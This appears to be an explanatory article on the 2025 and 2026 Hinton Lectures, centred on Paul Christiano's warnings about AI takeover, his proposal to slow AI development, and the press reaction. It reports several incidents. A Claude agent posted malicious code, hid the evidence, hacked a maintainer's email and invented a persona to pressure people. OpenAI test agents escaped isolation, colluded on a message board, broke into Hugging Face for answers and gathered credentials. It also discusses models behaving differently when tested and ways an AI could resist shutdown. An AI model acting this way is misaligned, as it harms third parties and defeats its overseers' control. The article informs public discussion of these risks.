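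The 2025 lectures received little press coverage. BetaKit's sponsored article was only a preview. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC (2026), gave the lectures their most substantial coverage, a 54-minute episode of its radio programme *Ideas* in February. The episode description, reproduced on Metacast's *How can we prevent AI from becoming a menace?* (2026), presents the gravity of AI's risks as something "most people agree on", so the episode probably wasn't hostile to the lectures.

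Evans described what goes wrong in much more detail than how to fix it, although the Global Risk Institute called the event "solutions-oriented". His main recommendations were legible reasoning and a mature science of alignment.

One audience member, writing as curiousintelligence in *Navigating the Future of Intelligence*, left "both grounded and unsettled". Because companies often fine-tune models on narrow, specialised data, the writer advised them to keep monitoring a model after they start using it. The writer found it most provocative when Hinton described advanced AI as closer to a new species than to a tool and suggested that people might stay safe by giving it maternal instincts.

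## Paul Christiano's 2026 lectures: takeover risk and the case for slowing down

Paul Christiano gave the third Hinton Lectures in November 2026. Evans had mostly discussed models that misbehave in the laboratory. Christiano argued that similar faults could let AI systems take over the world within a few years. He said developers should stop training bigger models until people have better ways to prevent a takeover.

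Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and helped develop RLHF there. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where he leads research into the inner workings of neural networks. He was technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, where he built up the government's ability to evaluate AI.

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. In the foundation's announcement, he called the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever". In his own statement that month, he said he didn't think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

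Christiano had long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His view of how things could go wrong has changed less. Apart from the timing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

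### "Something like a coin flip"

Christiano began on November 9 with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He explained that in an AI takeover, AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

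By this definition, a takeover need not kill anyone. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, during the takeover or soon afterwards if the Earth became uninhabitable. But Wells quotes him as saying that even if everyone survived, the takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. He also saw a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He hoped that governments would slow developers down, but thought the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

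These odds don't come from a scientific model. In September, Christiano had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of human control within one year and 15 per cent within three, which he acknowledged were subjective judgments (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*). The coin-flip odds are consistent with the 15 per cent estimate, because that estimate allowed for the possibility that developers would slow down.

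### Is AI the likeliest cause of death?

Christiano also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". This was the most widely reported line of the week.

Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths, and heart disease for somewhat under a fifth. The table multiplies the coin-flip chance of a takeover by several possible chances of dying in one. It assumes that everyone who doesn't die that way has a one-in-four chance of dying of cancer.

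| Chance of dying if there is a takeover | Overall chance of dying because of AI | Overall chance of dying of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% |

AI becomes a more likely cause of death than cancer when the overall chance of dying because of AI passes 20 per cent. Christiano's claim could therefore be true even if almost four in five of his listeners died of something else.

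Wells's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us", is much stronger than what Christiano said. "Probably" means a chance above 50 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance of takeover doesn't meet that threshold even if a takeover would kill everyone.

The weaker claim is also doubtful, because the coin flip assumes development at full speed. At the September figure of 15 per cent, AI would be a less likely cause of death than cancer even if a takeover were certain to kill everyone. For Christiano to be right, the risk has to be higher than he thought in September, or much of it has to come after the first three years. He may well have believed both. The claim is also more plausible for a student in the audience than for a 90-year-old, who is less likely to live long enough to see a takeover.

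### From cheating on tests to deceiving people

Christiano traced the danger to reward hacking. As a model's tasks become longer and more realistic, some ways of cheating involve getting around people, such as someone who has to approve its work.

Christiano's example was a safety test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. Then, in Christiano's words, "It ran into humans as an obstacle." Field reported that the agent hid the evidence, hacked the email of the person who maintained the code, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

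Christiano also discussed a larger case that began at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

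Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. An earlier training run had also rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have taught the main model involved to try similar things.

Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had solved the problem. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

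One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still aimed to get the solution. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Given Christiano's argument, this is the most worrying detail, because access to other people's computers helps with almost any goal. Researchers who fear a takeover have long predicted that capable systems would seek such access.

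Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Although the damage was limited, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

In both cases the agents were trying to finish a task, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had loosened their safeguards, so they were more likely than an ordinary chatbot to attack someone. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and the incident is good evidence for what Christiano told journalists in October: "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create". He described the harm from such incidents so far as "very small-scale" but thought that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul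 Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

OpenAI responded by locking away the main model, isolating its tests more strictly and spending more computing power on monitoring what models write in their reasoning. These are sensible fixes, but they depend on people or other models noticing bad behaviour. Christiano raised a related weakness of testing on the third night. Models can recognise a test, and he said they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Evans had shown his audience a model whose written reasoning showed that it recognised a test.

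### Why it might be hard to switch off

The second lecture, on November 10, was about AI that speeds up its own development. AI already does part of the work of AI research. If it does more, better models should arrive sooner, and those models can do even more of the work. Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months.

People would find such a process hard to supervise. In October Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so developers would have to use AI to measure and review other AI. Steinhardt had called AI monitors the best solution available. Christiano also expects developers to need them, but he is more worried than Steinhardt about relying on them.

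Christiano argued that a system trying to undermine human control could make it hard for people to turn it off. It could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other, and if a government tried to shut it down, it could create confusion about what was going on. Gibbs quotes him as saying that a person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was causing the problem or whether it was "a government abusing AI or tech companies abusing AI".

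There were small examples of this in 2026. The Claude agent invented a supporter to put pressure on the people in its way. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, although one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed this delay among the main findings.

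But the confusion lasted days, and once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the tests. Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself, working through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It had to use an open model because the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests. A system that could hold off a government would need to be far more capable than these agents. Christiano's argument therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves and whether defenders benefit as quickly as attackers.

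### "Our brakes are not good enough"

On the third night, Christiano discussed what companies and governments should do. He argued that markets and legal liability wouldn't be enough to make AI safe. Competition encourages each developer to think "if I don't do this, someone else will", which he said could create a "race to the bottom". Liability deters companies by making them pay for harm afterwards, but after a takeover there might be no court able to collect.

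He looked instead to audits and to cooperation between the United States and China. The AI Safety Foundation's programme for the evening also listed scientific oversight and shared safety standards.

Christiano's most controversial proposal was to slow down immediately. He thought there was a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it, but by then they might not be able to. He thought it would be especially dangerous if the US decided that further development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the important technology. The US would then have to choose between continuing development it considered dangerous and stopping while its rival continued.

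Christiano told the audience, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He therefore wanted developers to slow down until they had the means to slow down later. He described this as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while people build better safeguards, which would not mean giving up AI.

Even someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 5 per cent rather than 50 could still want a reliable way to stop. The harder problem is that slowing down now takes much of the same cooperation that Christiano fears will be missing later. If competition will prevent a company from stopping when the danger is obvious, it may also do so now, while the danger is in dispute.

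Perhaps the best answer is that waiting makes cooperation harder, because the technology becomes more valuable and spreads to more countries. It is also unclear when the slowdown should end. Without an agreed test of whether the brakes work, companies could resume too early under commercial pressure, or governments could keep extending the slowdown. Audits might provide such a test if the companies accepted the results.

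### Would a caring superintelligence be a takeover?

Hinton closed the series in conversation with Sínead Bovell and disagreed with Christiano about what to aim for. Hinton thinks humans shouldn't expect to control a superintelligence at all, so they must train it to care about them. In 2025 he had similarly suggested giving AI maternal instincts.

Hinton might count a superintelligence that cared about people as a success even if nobody could stop it, but it would meet Christiano's definition of a takeover. It could overrule people for their own good, as a mother often overrules a small child. People would be alive and perhaps very well looked after, but they would have lost the self-determination that Christiano wants to keep.

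Hinton's plan also leaves less room for error, because a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would have to care about people in the right way from the start, whereas developers who keep control of a system can correct its goals later. Hinton could reply that planning to keep control is pointless if nobody can keep it. Under either plan, developers would have to give an AI system the goals they intend, and Evans's experiments suggest that they can't yet do this reliably.

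### A week later, on a podcast

Christiano gave more figures in a podcast interview on November 16, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Some writers mixed these up with the figures from the lectures, but the interview was mostly about the next year, while the coin-flip estimate in the lectures was about the next three years.

| Date | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | All things considered | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
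| November 9 (lecture) | AI takeover | Development at full speed | "Something like a coin flip" in three years |
| November 16 (podcast) | AI takeover | All things considered | About 10% in one year |
| November 16 (podcast) | AI takeover | Development at full speed | "Significantly more" than 10% in one year |
| November 16 (podcast) | Superintelligence | No slowdown | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" in one year |

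Christiano's one-year estimate of takeover risk had more than doubled since September, if a takeover and a catastrophic loss of control are roughly the same thing. One reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

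He also made a narrower demand than in the lectures, that the companies stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He thought that protection would take at least a few months, and possibly six to 12. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. A company that slowed down for safety could lose its lead to a rival that had stolen its methods.

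This partly answers the worry that a slowdown would help China, since improvements that are easy to steal don't give the US much of a lead. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

Christiano was not optimistic about the technical alternatives. He said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help with the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while improving themselves.

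How urgent this is depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Christiano's figures imply about a two-in-three chance that it will take more than a year, even without a slowdown.

If AI that could overthrow the government is decades away, governments probably have time to find better ways to slow or stop AI development before anyone needs them, and the case for stopping immediately is weaker. But nobody knows how much time there is, and Christiano called it an urgent priority to find out whether such AI is three, six or 12 months away.

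### Alarm, approval and ridicule

The 2026 lectures received far more press attention than the 2025 ones. Gibbs covered them twice in *Newsweek*, mostly by reporting what Christiano said. The Canadian journalist Paul Wells wrote that the week had made the risks feel "more real and urgent". Mowshowitz, who wrote mainly about the podcast, largely approved and told readers that Christiano's words mattered more than his own commentary.

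The critics focused on Christiano's position at OpenAI. Dellinger, in *Gizmodo*, asked why someone who believed all this would "continue to build the death machine". He accepted that such researchers have expertise, but pointed out that some work for non-profits that need to raise money, and "urgency can be a great fundraiser". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, called the lecture a "bizarre appearance" and thought Christiano's seat on the board undermined his warning.

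Wilkins's headline relies on a misattributed quote. The line about being "dead or enslaved" within a year, with its estimate of "maybe 20 percent", came from Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Dellinger had quoted both men and attributed the line correctly.

Pointing out this error isn't enough to answer the complaint about the board seat. The complaint doesn't show that Christiano is wrong about the risk, and he may be able to do more about it as a member of the safety committee than as an outsider. But the position also gives him a share of the responsibility if OpenAI doesn't slow down.

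Before the lectures, some people in AI safety had objected to Christiano joining OpenAI's nonprofit board. In the LessWrong comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one person was "sad and disappointed" by the appointment and argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another commenter was less troubled and thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to take such roles.
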